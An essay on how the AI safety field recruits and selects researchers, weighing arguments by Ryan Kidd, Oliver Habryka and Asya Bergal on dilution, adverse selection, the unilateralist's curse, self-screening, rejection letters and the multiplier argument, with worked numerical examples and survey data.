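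Habryka wants founders of safety organisations to first show good strategic judgement in public writing. He thinks the best organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problem, but he says that even this isn't a great predictor and that he doesn't really know what is. Kidd describes an early bet that worked. When he first approached Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, about mentoring at MATS, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd knew, little mentoring experience. Kidd now considers him one of the most impactful mentors and researchers in the field. But Kidd chose this example in hindsight, and it doesn't show how many similar bets failed.

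Newcomers need supervision, which takes up mentors' time. Suppose the time spent on each newcomer would otherwise have produced 5 units. An unscreened newcomer is still worth admitting, since they produce 11 units on average, but someone whom selectors know to be ordinary is not. If that time would have produced 20 units, admitting people at random loses 9 units per newcomer. A programme could then break even by finding a pool in which about one person in 50 is a star, twice the original rate, which doesn't require brilliant selectors. When mentors are scarce, even a fairly poor filter can be worth using, which is a decent argument for a competitive fellowship. It doesn't justify discouraging people from studying or working on their own, since that takes no mentoring time.

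### Newcomers may arrive faster than they learn

Fast growth may also make the people already in the field less effective. Kidd mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. Dilution is a fall in average skill, judgement or shared understanding.

A commenter on Kidd's post explained the worry using the example of Eternal September. Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, used to get a wave of new students every September, and regular users taught them how to behave. In 1993, a large internet provider began letting its customers in all year round, and the regulars could no longer keep up. The commenter thinks that when a research field grows too fast, new people don't have time to absorb what others know and pass it on, so newcomers increasingly learn from other newcomers.

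Suppose it takes two years to absorb what the field knows, and nobody leaves. If the field grows by 25% a year, which is Kidd's figure for researchers who end up working in AI safety, 36% of its people at any time will have been there for less than two years. That leaves almost two experienced people for each newcomer. Kidd wants to consider growing the field 10- to 100-fold in eight years. For tenfold growth, the field would grow by a third each year and 44% of its people would be new, which looks manageable on these assumptions. For hundredfold growth, it would grow by 78% a year and 68% would be new, so each experienced person would have about two newcomers to teach.

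Kidd says he doesn't really understand the concern. He wants later stages to keep standards up, but he also points out that most smart people don't work on AI safety, and that until recently academics found it hard to recognise the subject as a discipline. Wider recruitment could therefore bring in people better than the current average. Even if the average fell, he expects the total to rise.

He is right that a falling average isn't necessarily a loss. If 100 researchers who produce 10 units each are joined by 100 who produce 4, the average falls from 10 to 7, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,400. The field would be worse off only if the newcomers reduced each original researcher's output by more than 4 units, perhaps by taking up their time or lowering the quality of discussion. People who warn of dilution need to show a loss of that kind.

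The commenter who brought up Eternal September suggested two ways that wide outreach could do harm. First, filtering takes money and the time of highly skilled people, and a flood of applications forces selectors to judge each one faster, so they overlook more good candidates. Second, people need strong peers in order to develop. If outreach fills local groups with weaker members, a promising student may never become good enough for ARENA or MATS, and high standards at those programmes won't help her. This second point is the best answer to Kidd, because the harm happens before his later filters apply. But splitting the groups could solve the problem. A university society can run an introductory course for anyone and a separate reading group for people who have finished it, although somebody then has to run both.

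Nobody in the exchange had measured whether fast growth has lowered the quality of work across the field. Habryka and Kidd disagree about whether fellows at MATS have got better or worse. Kidd noted that the leading AI companies grew two- or threefold each year after the memo, apparently without worrying about dilution. Habryka replied that this was quite bad for the world. Kidd agreed that it wasn't good, but thought it was also bad that safety had failed to keep up. The comparison doesn't settle much, because companies get faster feedback when they hire too many poor engineers and their products stop working.

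### Some work may not divide among many people

Nate Soares of MIRI claimed in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that two good ones together don't get much further than either would alone. This could happen if each researcher has spent years forming a picture of the problem that nobody else can easily adopt. A new colleague couldn't do half the work without first rebuilding that picture, and she might well end up with a different one.

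Amdahl's law is a formula for how much extra processors can speed up a job when some steps must wait for others. It applies equally well to people. Suppose a problem would take one person 20 years, and half of the work has to happen in sequence. Ten people can finish the other half in one year, for a total of 11 years. A hundred people would need 10.1 years, and no number of people could finish in less than ten.

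If dangerous AI is going to arrive in eight years, a bigger team won't finish the safety work that has to be done in sequence in time. More time would help, so research that speeds up AI is more harmful. A recruit who brings dangerous AI a month closer leaves one month less for the sequential work, and other recruits can't make up for that loss. Anyone who accepts this should want few people working on the problem and be especially wary of those whose results companies could use.

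But researchers who can't share one approach can still try different ones. Suppose each researcher, working independently, has a 2% chance of solving the problem within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten researchers and 87% with 100, without any of them speeding up the others. On this view, it can make sense to want many more researchers even though they don't stack, and Kidd does expect outreach and growth to produce new lines of research.

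Those figures depend on the attempts being independent, and there are reasons to think they often aren't. A critic of Kidd's post finds it very hard to get other people to work on the right problem, because they keep drifting to an easier but useless one. He accused MATS of doing the same, then admitted that he had given no argument for this. Kidd answered that a committee of experts helps MATS choose its mentors. Another commenter thought would-be founders would copy what already exists if they looked to incubators and investors for ideas. If 90 of 100 newcomers choose one of three fashionable topics, the field has far fewer than 100 independent attempts.

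A MATS mentor described how career incentives add to the problem. In 2017 he spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety. He produced some blog posts but nothing an employer would easily recognise as an achievement, though he thinks the internship helped him think more deeply later. He observed that fellows today help their careers most by finishing a project other people can understand, even when their mentor would prefer them to think. For his latest group he chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole period thinking. This approach is selective, but it favours patience and may turn away an applicant with an excellent publication record.

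Plenty of safety work can be divided among teams, which can test a model for help with biological weapons, for hacking and for manipulation at the same time. Kidd counted only three or four decent-sized organisations that evaluate models for safety, and saw room for many more specialists. Even Yudkowsky, on his page for recruits, set aside some tasks for people who weren't geniuses. The serial argument supports a high bar for foundational theory, where one person may need to hold the whole problem in mind, but it is a poor reason to turn away someone who wants to build evaluations.

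### Applicants know more than selectors do

Habryka worries mainly about adverse selection, in which a filter attracts or admits the wrong people because applicants know more about themselves than selectors do. In November 2025, he told Kidd that the economics of lemons, which he had just explained in "Paranoia: A Beginner's Guide", applied directly to grants and programme applications.

A lemon is a bad used car. Its seller knows it is bad, but buyers can't tell, so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find the price too low and keep their cars. The cars left on the market are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars decide not to sell.

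Grant applicants know whether they care about preventing a catastrophe or mainly want a salary and a line on their CV, but a grantmaker sees only their applications. As money and prestige come into the field, more people have a reason to learn how to sound committed. Grantmakers then have to demand more proof, and sincere applicants with good alternatives may decide that applying isn't worth the trouble.

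Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and 100 of them have the understanding its selectors are looking for. The selectors ask everyone to explain why AI might be dangerous. All 100 answer convincingly, as do 90 of the other 900, so 190 people pass and 53% of them have that understanding. Then good sample answers spread online, and half of the 900 learn to give one. Now 550 people pass and only 18% of them have the understanding, so passing is much weaker evidence of it than before.

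Habryka worries less about imitation than about rejected people working to weaken the filters, which is the outcome he warned Kidd about. He compares this to elite universities, where he sees people who would not have been there in earlier decades pushing for lower admission standards and inflated grades. He says one should be very careful about creating opponents who have built an identity around belonging to the group.

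Kidd, however, says MATS has raised its bar with every cohort for four years, and that he hasn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. He accepts that the pressure may come later or affect the field as a whole, and he acknowledges Habryka's long experience with the Long-Term Future Fund. He also doubts that such pressure has been fatal to elite universities, and thinks AI safety is far from that point.

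Kidd's experience is good evidence about open pressure, which a programme director would probably notice, but much weaker evidence about imitation, because a selector who has been fooled doesn't know it. Kidd also cited the falling acceptance rate at MATS. Habryka replied that his theory predicts this, since a more attractive programme draws more people who want to game it. But the rate would also fall if the programme became popular with excellent applicants, so it doesn't support one view over the other.

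Kidd compared MATS with SPAR, which is larger and less selective, and said he would bet that SPAR's participants have significantly less research impact on average. Habryka agreed that MATS would do worse if it accepted everyone. They disagree about how quickly a filter loses its value as the number of people outside it grows.

Another field-builder, who disclosed a conflict of interest like Kidd's, pointed out that investment banks, consulting firms and trading firms have many applicants trying to look like good candidates, and still seem to do fine. The commenter's strong but "potentially unfair" reaction was that Habryka's argument sounded like a justification for keeping the community small and comfortable. If AI safety has to grow enormously, it may have to put up with some schemers.

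The same commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison: a trading firm that hires a fraud will see it in the accounts, but in AI safety it is often hard to tell whether someone is working on the right thing or just looks busy. According to another commenter, nonprofits in the field get their feedback mostly from funders, AI companies and local prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area, any of which may reward the wrong work. So competitive industries show that an organisation can select well under pressure when it finds out later who was good. A safety programme could get some of that benefit by checking what its former fellows have achieved after several years, provided it can agree on what counts as an achievement.

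Outreach can select badly even when nobody is pretending. Someone who helped MIRI recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020 warned that the people easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused about strategy. A recruiter who judges outreach by the number of conversions would see them as successes.

Habryka's advice is the title of another piece he published that week, "Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out". People who hear it early have given up less, and are less likely to feel that the field owes them something. But selectors know least about people early on. If output is heavy-tailed, rejecting someone at that stage may lose one of the few people who would contribute most, though waiting may create the opponent Habryka fears. A programme can reduce these risks by being honest about people's chances from the start and letting them apply again.

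### The chance of serious harm

Scarce mentoring can justify limiting places, but a harm threshold is justified only if there is a real chance that some entrants will do serious damage. If the earlier pool contains one star worth 1,000 units and one person who will do 2,000 units of harm, the average newcomer is worth minus 9 units. Admitting fewer people at random reduces the expected loss but never turns it into a gain, so the field would do better to stop recruiting until it can recognise the dangerous person. If the harm is only 500 units, the average newcomer is worth about 6, and open admission is still worthwhile if mentoring takes little time.

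A commenter on Kidd's post argued that founders in AI safety should be cautious because their organisations could make a catastrophe more likely. Investors like founders who take risks because investors can't lose more than they put in, and one huge success pays for many failures. The harm a safety organisation could do has no such limit. Kidd thinks significant harm is relatively hard to do, given how much of the economy is already pushing AI forward, except by starting a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy organisation. Those are large exceptions, as people worried about AI risk have founded leading AI companies before. They also suggest that harm is heavy-tailed, with a few people responsible for most of it.

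Habryka had already acted on a similar fear. From August 2021, his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran an office in Berkeley for people working on catastrophic risks and related causes. Around 500 to 600 people used it, including guests, and rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Early in 2023, Lightcone decided to close it by the end of March. The team had planned to move the office to a nearby inn, but Habryka chose a "clean break" to reconsider Lightcone's relationship with the people it served, according to the announcement in LessWrong's *Open and welcome thread february 2023* (2023).

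Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace had written down their reasons in internal messages on 26 January, which Habryka later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Habryka found much alignment research suspiciously hard to distinguish from capabilities research, and he thought people concerned about AI risk had been responsible for a very substantial share of progress towards AGI. Many alignment researchers had also told him they found it hard to think clearly in the social environment of the time. Pace, by contrast, had thought the office worth running for most of the period, and he wanted to move on mainly because the team could do something better with its time. He believed Habryka was questioning whether their help improved the world at all.

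Some readers couldn't see how the reasons led to the decision. One reasonably asked what the community's part in OpenAI's creation, more than seven years earlier, had to do with closing an office in 2023, and whether anything harmful had happened there in the last six months. Lightcone published weekly counts of keycard users, but these don't measure whether those people's work did good or harm. Habryka based the decision on his judgement of the whole community, and he closed the office to everyone instead of trying to identify the people who might do damage.

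## The case for asking newcomers to screen themselves

Nobody can bar people from AI safety research. Lightcone could close an office, but it couldn't stop anyone from doing the research at home. Some people in the field therefore want newcomers to judge their own fitness and stay out if they are unsuited. A newcomer may know, for instance, that she is careless with secrets, which a selector would struggle to find out. But someone who mainly wants an impressive job has little reason to screen herself out, so self-screening can only work on people who are trying to do good.

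### The argument over "self filter to some extent"

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, written by a student, responds to a post about buying time before dangerous AI arrives. The student took the post to mean that weaker researchers should do something else, but a commenter replied that it contained no such blanket advice. The student mainly objected that this attitude ignores people's ability to improve. They argued that the community treats ability as fixed and easy to measure, even though a year of alignment work reveals little about how good someone will become. The student also guessed that constant hints about not being good enough were a large cause of burnout.

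The commenter who compared alignment to medicine wanted people to "self filter to some extent" but didn't explain what they should look for in themselves. Most newcomers probably think first of talent, but a talented researcher can still do harm by publishing something she should have kept private. Screening for talent may also lead newcomers to leave because they are weak at mathematics, even though they would have done no harm.

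Another critic thought the student was confusing what is nice with what works. If people really aren't good enough, the critic wrote, their effort doesn't help solve alignment, however unpleasant that is to hear. The student accepted the criticism as legitimate but still believed that most people could improve far more than anyone expects, because most have never tried very hard. The student also thought effective altruists were severely overconfident in their ability to judge people's potential.

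Someone who had left the field gave the most direct support for self-screening. They had fallen below the cut-off and wished they had given up earlier. They thought it would have helped if AI safety resources had told people like them not to try, though they weren't sure they would have believed it. They now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning, and feared that pushing too many people into safety work would make more people suffer as they had.

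That is a good reason to give honest careers advice, but it doesn't show that the person's research was harming anyone else. The new job matters too, since work in practical machine learning can involve building harmless software or making AI more capable.

### When one person's mistake is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) makes a more general argument for holding back, which applies even to people who are able, unselfish and unbiased. Suppose several such people could each do something that affects everyone, and each decides based on her own estimate of its value. If the act is harmful, it will still happen as long as one of them overestimates its value badly enough. The more people who could do it, the more likely this becomes. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

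One of its examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported one or two dozen European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The effect can be large. Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and each person estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person acts if her estimate is above 0. A single person acts only if her error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With *N* people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841 to the power *N*. The chance that at least one acts is therefore 58% with five people and 82% with ten, even though each is as careful as the single person.

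To bring the combined risk for ten people back to 16%, each would have to act only if their estimate is above about 1.1, instead of 0. Each will then do the harmful act less than 2% of the time. If the act is truly worth +1, at least one of the ten will still go ahead more than 99% of the time. But if only one person can do it and she wrongly believes that nine others could too, using the higher threshold lowers her chance of going ahead from 84% to about 45%.

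Bostrom and colleagues also calculated the bar that gives the best overall results when good and bad acts are equally common. When the acts' values varied as much as people's errors in judging them, the best bar was 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. So each member of even a small group should be much more cautious than a person deciding alone.

### Ways to lift the curse

The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. The simplest way is to share information and reasoning with the others before deciding. This doesn't always work, because people may still disagree afterwards or may not know who else could act. When the act is publishing something dangerous, telling the others about it could itself cause the harm.

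Someone who is thinking of acting alone and can't consult anyone can adjust her estimate of the act's value by asking what it would be worth if everyone else in her position had decided against it. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar adjustment when they bid less than they think the item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated its value most.

She can also keep her own opinion but defer to others on the decision, for instance by following a law or a majority vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could settle its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. If a vote is impossible, she can imagine one and act only if she thinks most of the others would approve.

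When a safety researcher asks colleagues to vote on whether to publish, the result depends on whom she includes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't carry out a project because they thought it was a bad idea and never learned how. If she asks only colleagues in her own specialism, she will hear mostly from people who already thought that specialism worthwhile.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, examines what happens when people make the adjustment perfectly but don't talk to each other. Suppose 15 people could each write the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If everyone follows her own impression and the paper is harmful, someone will write it 99% of the time. A rational person will notice that her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent. Their silence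 suggests that they all had a bad impression, so she should stay silent too. But if all 15 reason like this, they will stay silent whatever their impressions, so she can't learn anything from their silence.

The post's solution is for each person with a good impression to write the paper with about 15% probability. By its formulas, someone still writes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, which is worse than the 25% risk from one person deciding alone. A majority vote would approve a harmful paper less than 2% of the time. So thinking hard about the curse helps much less than asking colleagues does.

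Experiments suggest that people don't adjust enough. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants often acted when acting looked only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They also avoided being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from acting even when acting looked good. On balance they acted too often, but less so when only a few people could act and knew the stakes were high. People may behave differently with their own research than in scenarios, but these results support the advice to hold back.

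The historical record is less favourable to this case. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so had they voted, they would have told him to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against Bostrom and colleagues' paper.

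The paper replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that excessive respect for authority used to hold people back anyway. In that case, the curse did some good by offsetting that deference. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so they may have lost most of that restraint. AI safety researchers, who can publish on a forum right away, probably have even less.

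### Choices that affect everyone at once

The curse applies when one person can act on everyone's behalf, such as by publishing an information hazard. Most newcomers' research is different. Suppose ten people are each planning a separate small project, and each project has a true value of −1. Each person still misjudges her own project 16% of the time, so on average 1.6 projects go ahead. The harm and the benefit from good projects both grow in proportion to the number of people, and nobody has to raise her bar because of the others. If all ten had found the same dangerous technique, however, one of them could do the full damage by publishing it.

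The same researcher can therefore face different decisions within one project. She can try an idea on her own computer without worrying about how many others might try it. Before publishing a technique that others could misuse, she should ask people who might object. So the curse is a good reason to consult others before publishing, but a poor reason to tell a newcomer not to enter the field.

Founding an organisation can also affect everyone. If another frontier AI company would make the race more dangerous, it takes only one overoptimistic team to start it. The team needs investors and staff, but it only has to find some who share its optimism.

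A commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* generally recommended getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation. The commenter argued that founders constantly have to decide what is best without the mentors that people in entry-level jobs can rely on, and that they often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The commenter struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone asked whether Apollo Research had one at the start. The question was fair, because Hobbhahn had begun safety research only in 2022.

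Newcomers can suffer from the curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues note that when any one person can block something, the same mathematics implies that too little will happen instead of too much. Suppose a newcomer whose work would be worth +1 consults five experienced researchers and will give up if any of them advises her to. If their errors are like those in the earlier example, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly discourage her. She would do better to follow the majority's advice.

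### Who heeds a warning

One participant in the *Culturally Broken* discussion recalled that a senior member of the community told them at a workshop in 2015 that they were probably not smart enough to work on alignment, and in particular not good enough at maths. The participant had by then studied maths and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged them, so they carried on. In 2017 the senior member admitted the mistake, although the participant added that they themselves hadn't yet done much impressive alignment research.

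After reading 80,000 Hours in 2017, another participant wrongly thought they were obviously unqualified for alignment work. They are glad they ignored that first impression.

These stories show that both newcomers and experts can misjudge newcomers, but not how often. People who wrongly gave up are unlikely to be reading an alignment forum five years later, and those who wrongly stayed may not know it. Nobody in the discussion had compared newcomers' opinions of themselves with the quality of their later work. A field-builder elsewhere claimed that very capable people often refuse to enter AI safety because of impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud despite being able. Recruiters do meet hesitant people, but they also have an incentive to think that those people should join.

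The main weakness of self-screening is that warnings most affect people who already doubt themselves. Overconfident people assume the warning is for someone else. Suppose that five of the ten people in the earlier example overestimate the value of the harmful act by 1 on average, while the other five are unbiased. If all ten act whenever their estimate is above 0, there is a 99% chance that at least one will do it. If the unbiased five act only when their estimate is above 1.1 and the overconfident five ignore the warning, the chance falls only to 97%.

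With ordinary research, a warning can leave the field worse off. Suppose 90 newcomers would each do 1 unit of good and 10 would each do 5 units of harm, for a total of +40. If a stern public warning deters 30 of the first group and one of the second, the total falls to +15. To make up for losing those 30, the warning would have to deter more than six of the ten harmful newcomers. These numbers are invented, but anyone issuing such a warning needs some reason to think it will deter the people who would do harm.

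Conscientious people don't always leave when they should, either. A commenter on the student's post described a trap in which people believe both that the world will end unless they help and that they aren't good enough to help. They see every day off as a betrayal and keep working until they break down. Telling such people that they lack talent may only make them feel worse.

Another commenter there worried less about people who are excited by the work and willing to stick with it for years, because they may improve and will at least have enjoyed it if they don't. The commenter worried more about those who work mainly from a vague sense of obligation, since creative research probably needs some enthusiasm. Whether they look forward to the work is therefore a more useful question for newcomers than how good they could become, because most people can answer it after a few weeks, while finding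 out how good they could become takes much longer.

### Trials, early feedback and rejection letters

A short project lets people replace some of this guesswork with experience. The participant whom the senior person had misjudged at the workshop argued that the best way to learn whether people can do something is to see them do it. The participant wanted more work trials, in which people try the actual tasks of a job, and less embarrassment about not being hired afterwards. They also wanted people to try many things, fail quickly and move on.

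AI Safety Camp lets newcomers do a first research project. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. The participant thought that MATS had more impact overall and that the camp's projects were probably weaker, but also that the camp's members were more junior. The worst likely result was that people would discover they disliked one type of safety research. A small project is an inexpensive way to find that out, although it seldom tests how someone would handle a dangerous finding.

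Trials can also turn into credentials. According to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Kidd, applicants practically need some tangible research output to get into MATS. That makes it harder for a newcomer to abandon a bad project.

Habryka advises telling people early that it isn't going to work out, but early feedback can be wrong, as the blunt feedback given to the person at the 2015 workshop was. A selector can reduce this risk by criticising the work instead of predicting the career. A newcomer who hears "Your experiment can't distinguish these two explanations" knows what to fix and can judge for herself whether she is able to. If she hears "You aren't smart enough" instead, she has to trust the selector's judgement of her whole future.

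A commenter with experience of large recruitment rounds similarly suggested, under *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, that programmes describe what strong candidates did and weaker ones missed, such as linking each risk they identified to its consequences, so that applicants could compare their own answers. The commenter warned that individual feedback takes a lot of work and, in some countries, can create legal trouble if it reveals unlawful discrimination. It therefore makes sense to give general advice to those who fail the first screening and personal comments only to those who reach the final rounds.

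Most of the rejection letters in that post encourage people to apply again. This is poor advice for someone who wants to study the inside of models but applied for a communications fellowship. Almost half of the letters recommend BlueDot, which can frustrate people who have already taken all its courses.

Some programmes do better. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter. It encourages overqualified applicants to teach on its programmes, puts near misses on a waiting list and directs people who chose the wrong stream to a more suitable one. Lateral Workshop tells its best rejected applicants that they were among the top candidates. Kairos, which runs SPAR, has tried to word its decision emails so that people whose strengths may lie elsewhere consider other options and those who might read too much into a rejection feel encouraged.

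It is hard to write one rejection email that suits both self-doubting and overconfident applicants, because a selector can see an applicant's score but not how she will react to bad news. Sending near misses a separate letter helps, since it tells the self-doubting ones that they came close without giving overconfident long shots the same encouragement. But nobody has shown that these letters change what people do next, and they can't help people who doubted themselves too much to apply.

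## The case for admitting more people

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, and Asya Bergal, who works at Coefficient Giving, would like more of those hesitant people to apply. Kidd argued for this in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) and Bergal in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (early 2026). Both have an interest in the outcome, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between strangers, because MATS is one of the biggest grantees of Bergal's team. Kidd also calls his post "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like".

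Kidd and Bergal mainly want a bigger field. Other critics of how the field selects researchers care more about who gets in, and complain that a small circle of funders, fellowships and companies keeps choosing people who think alike. Doubling MATS's intake would not necessarily address that complaint.

### Is there enough for them to do?

Kidd thinks plenty of research agendas could absorb more people, so newcomers would have useful work to do. His examples include AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing damage even if it has bad aims; scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check; and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

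Kidd's growth rates suggest that the field is limited by places rather than by interest. If applications to MATS kept growing 1.8-fold a year and the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold, then after eight years applications would have grown about 110-fold and the number of researchers only sixfold. That growth in researchers is well short of even the tenfold at the bottom of his range.

The figure for applications is uncertain, though. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly 20-fold in three years, or about 2.7-fold a year. The two figures may differ because they start from different cohorts. More applications also needn't mean more suitable people, since the same person can apply to several cohorts and a prestigious programme attracts people who mainly want the prestige.

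According to Kidd's figures, applications to be a mentor grow 2.2-fold a year, even faster than applications to be a fellow. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. So many people are willing to supervise newcomers, but MATS lacks mentors it considers good enough, or money to support their fellows. If many of the rejected mentors are competent, the field could train far more people than it does, but if they aren't, adding places would make supervision worse.

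Oliver Habryka of LessWrong doesn't think a lack of places is the problem. He told Kidd that anyone who only wants to scale up the field can work at Anthropic or DeepMind, which "can consume tons of talent". His deeper objection is that much of this work achieves little. He claimed that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about as aligned as whatever Anthropic is building, despite all of Anthropic's safety researchers. He gave no measurements for this, and Kidd replied that he doesn't consider Anthropic's safety work worthless.

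The disagreement about whether typical research is worth anything matters more than the one about average quality. Kidd expects a larger field to do more good in total even if the average researcher is worse, which holds as long as the newcomers' research is worth something. If the typical project is worth nothing, ten times as many would also be worth nothing, and they would still take up money and mentors' time.

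Kidd prefers to create places by founding organisations. A commenter on his post argued that founders might matter more than employees, because an organisation can usually hire a reasonable substitute for someone who turns down a job, but if a founder gives up, the organisation and all its jobs may never exist. Habryka expects that young people encouraged to start something will mostly end up selling AI companies "vaguely safety-adjacent" training tasks, which he guesses makes things worse. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. Habryka replied that these tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more companies selling them would appear within a year or two.

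Kidd and Habryka also discussed seven recent organisations that an incubator had helped launch. Kidd was pleased to see them. Habryka was excited about two, quite negative about one, and neutral or confused about the other four. Coming from a critic, that isn't a bad record. It would justify founding more organisations unless the one he disliked does more harm than the two he liked do good.

### The multiplier argument

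Bergal argues that many people now taking research or policy jobs at the larger safety organisations would do more good by bringing others into the field, which she calls capacity-building. She starts from the multiplier argument. A person can spend some time on research, or use the same time to persuade an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of their career. Persuading the friend nearly doubles what the person achieves in a lifetime.

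If a researcher with 30 working years left spends one of them recruiting a friend who also works for 30 years, together they do 59 years of research instead of the 30 she would have done alone. But if the friend would have joined six months later anyway, her year of recruiting adds only half a year of research, a net loss of six months.

Some of the people whose stories Bergal collected say that support made their work possible, and others say that it sped them up. Marius Hobbhahn says his organisation wouldn't exist without MATS. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, thinks that being around people in Oxford who already worried about AI made her take the issue seriously perhaps six months sooner, though that led her to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell says he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful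 much faster.

Bergal accepts that the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own research would have been and on how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, calls it a "pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. That is true, but Bergal is talking about the next few people choosing between research and recruiting, and she thinks too few of them choose recruiting. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, suggested to her that researchers should spend more of their time helping with recruitment. They can then tell newcomers what the work is like while still doing research.

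The multiplier also shrinks if dangerous AI is close. Suppose it will arrive in five years. The researcher spends the first year recruiting her friend, and he spends the second year learning. She then contributes four years of research and he contributes three. Their total of seven years is 40% more than the five she would have done alone, rather than double.

Bergal told a commenter that short timelines mainly weaken the case for recruiting in high schools. She often sees people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter was more pessimistic and guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. Someone else argued that new people do most of their good by helping others understand AI and its risks, and very little through their research. The more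 pessimistic commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. If so, a field that expects AI to take over research soon should still recruit, but probably fewer researchers.

Recruits also give up other work they could have done. Another commenter had met dozens of people who felt pressured to move into AI regardless of their skills or interests, and couldn't see why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. A field-builder at Kairos answered that AI is an emergency, so many people should at least consider switching, and mentioned two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. These two examples leave out what public health lost. In the multiplier argument, the friend's whole career counts as a gain, which is right only if the friend would otherwise have done nothing valuable.

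Finally, the friend may do harm. The person who helped MIRI recruit at workshops said their clearest effect was on a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left determined to work on it. A few months later, that participant quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI. The recruiter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm. But a recruiter spends hours with someone and has almost no control over what that person does in the decades of work that follow. Kidd sympathised, but was less worried about MATS because very few of its alumni do capabilities work at the leading companies.

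### What 329 people said had influenced them

Bergal's main evidence that recruitment works is a survey her team ran in 2023, after a similar one in 2020. It asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. One section asked them to list their four most important influences without prompting, so they could answer "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". In that section, 60% of the respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

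Bergal acknowledges the survey's limits. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it was measuring. Because a funder was asking the questions, respondents may have been more likely to think of programmes it funds. The answers are also out of date, since they mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. Her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

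A more important problem for the argument about gates is that everyone in the survey was already in the field or likely to join it. Someone who joined a university group, found it off-putting and went into banking had no chance to answer. So the survey can show that many successful people came through these programmes, but not what proportion of participants benefited or how many would have found another way in.

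University groups were the most common influence, listed by 25% of respondents, followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11%). Only six people (2%) listed MATS, which was new at the time and had few alumni. Students could therefore come across the most common influences without winning a place on a fellowship, which supports Kidd's idea of admitting many people at first and selecting more strictly later.

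But many of these students had already been admitted to highly selective universities. In Bergal's collection, Max Nadeau, Adam Kaufman and Gabriel Wu came through groups at Harvard, Neel Nanda through one at Cambridge and Brewer through one at Oxford. Their groups could let in any student who turned up because the universities had already chosen the students. Kidd, who helped run a group at the University of Queensland, is a partial exception. The stories are good evidence that open groups work at highly selective universities, but weaker evidence that they would work elsewhere.

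### Sorting a larger crowd

A larger field also needs a way to sort its applicants. Kidd would be lenient early and strict later, which makes sense because admitting the wrong person gets more expensive. An unsuitable person on a free online course costs almost nothing. On the terms MATS advertised for autumn 2026, a ten-week fellow costs about $30,000 in stipend and computing alone, and takes up a mentor's time. By the later stage, selectors may also have a finished project to assess.

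The commenter who warned Kidd about Eternal September was worried about how much of skilled people's time selection takes. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 2,203 applications to MATS for summer 2026 would have taken one person over 18 working weeks. Language models narrowed these to 804 for the mentors' groups, which cuts the reading to less than seven weeks at the same rate, but no mentor considered the other 1,399.

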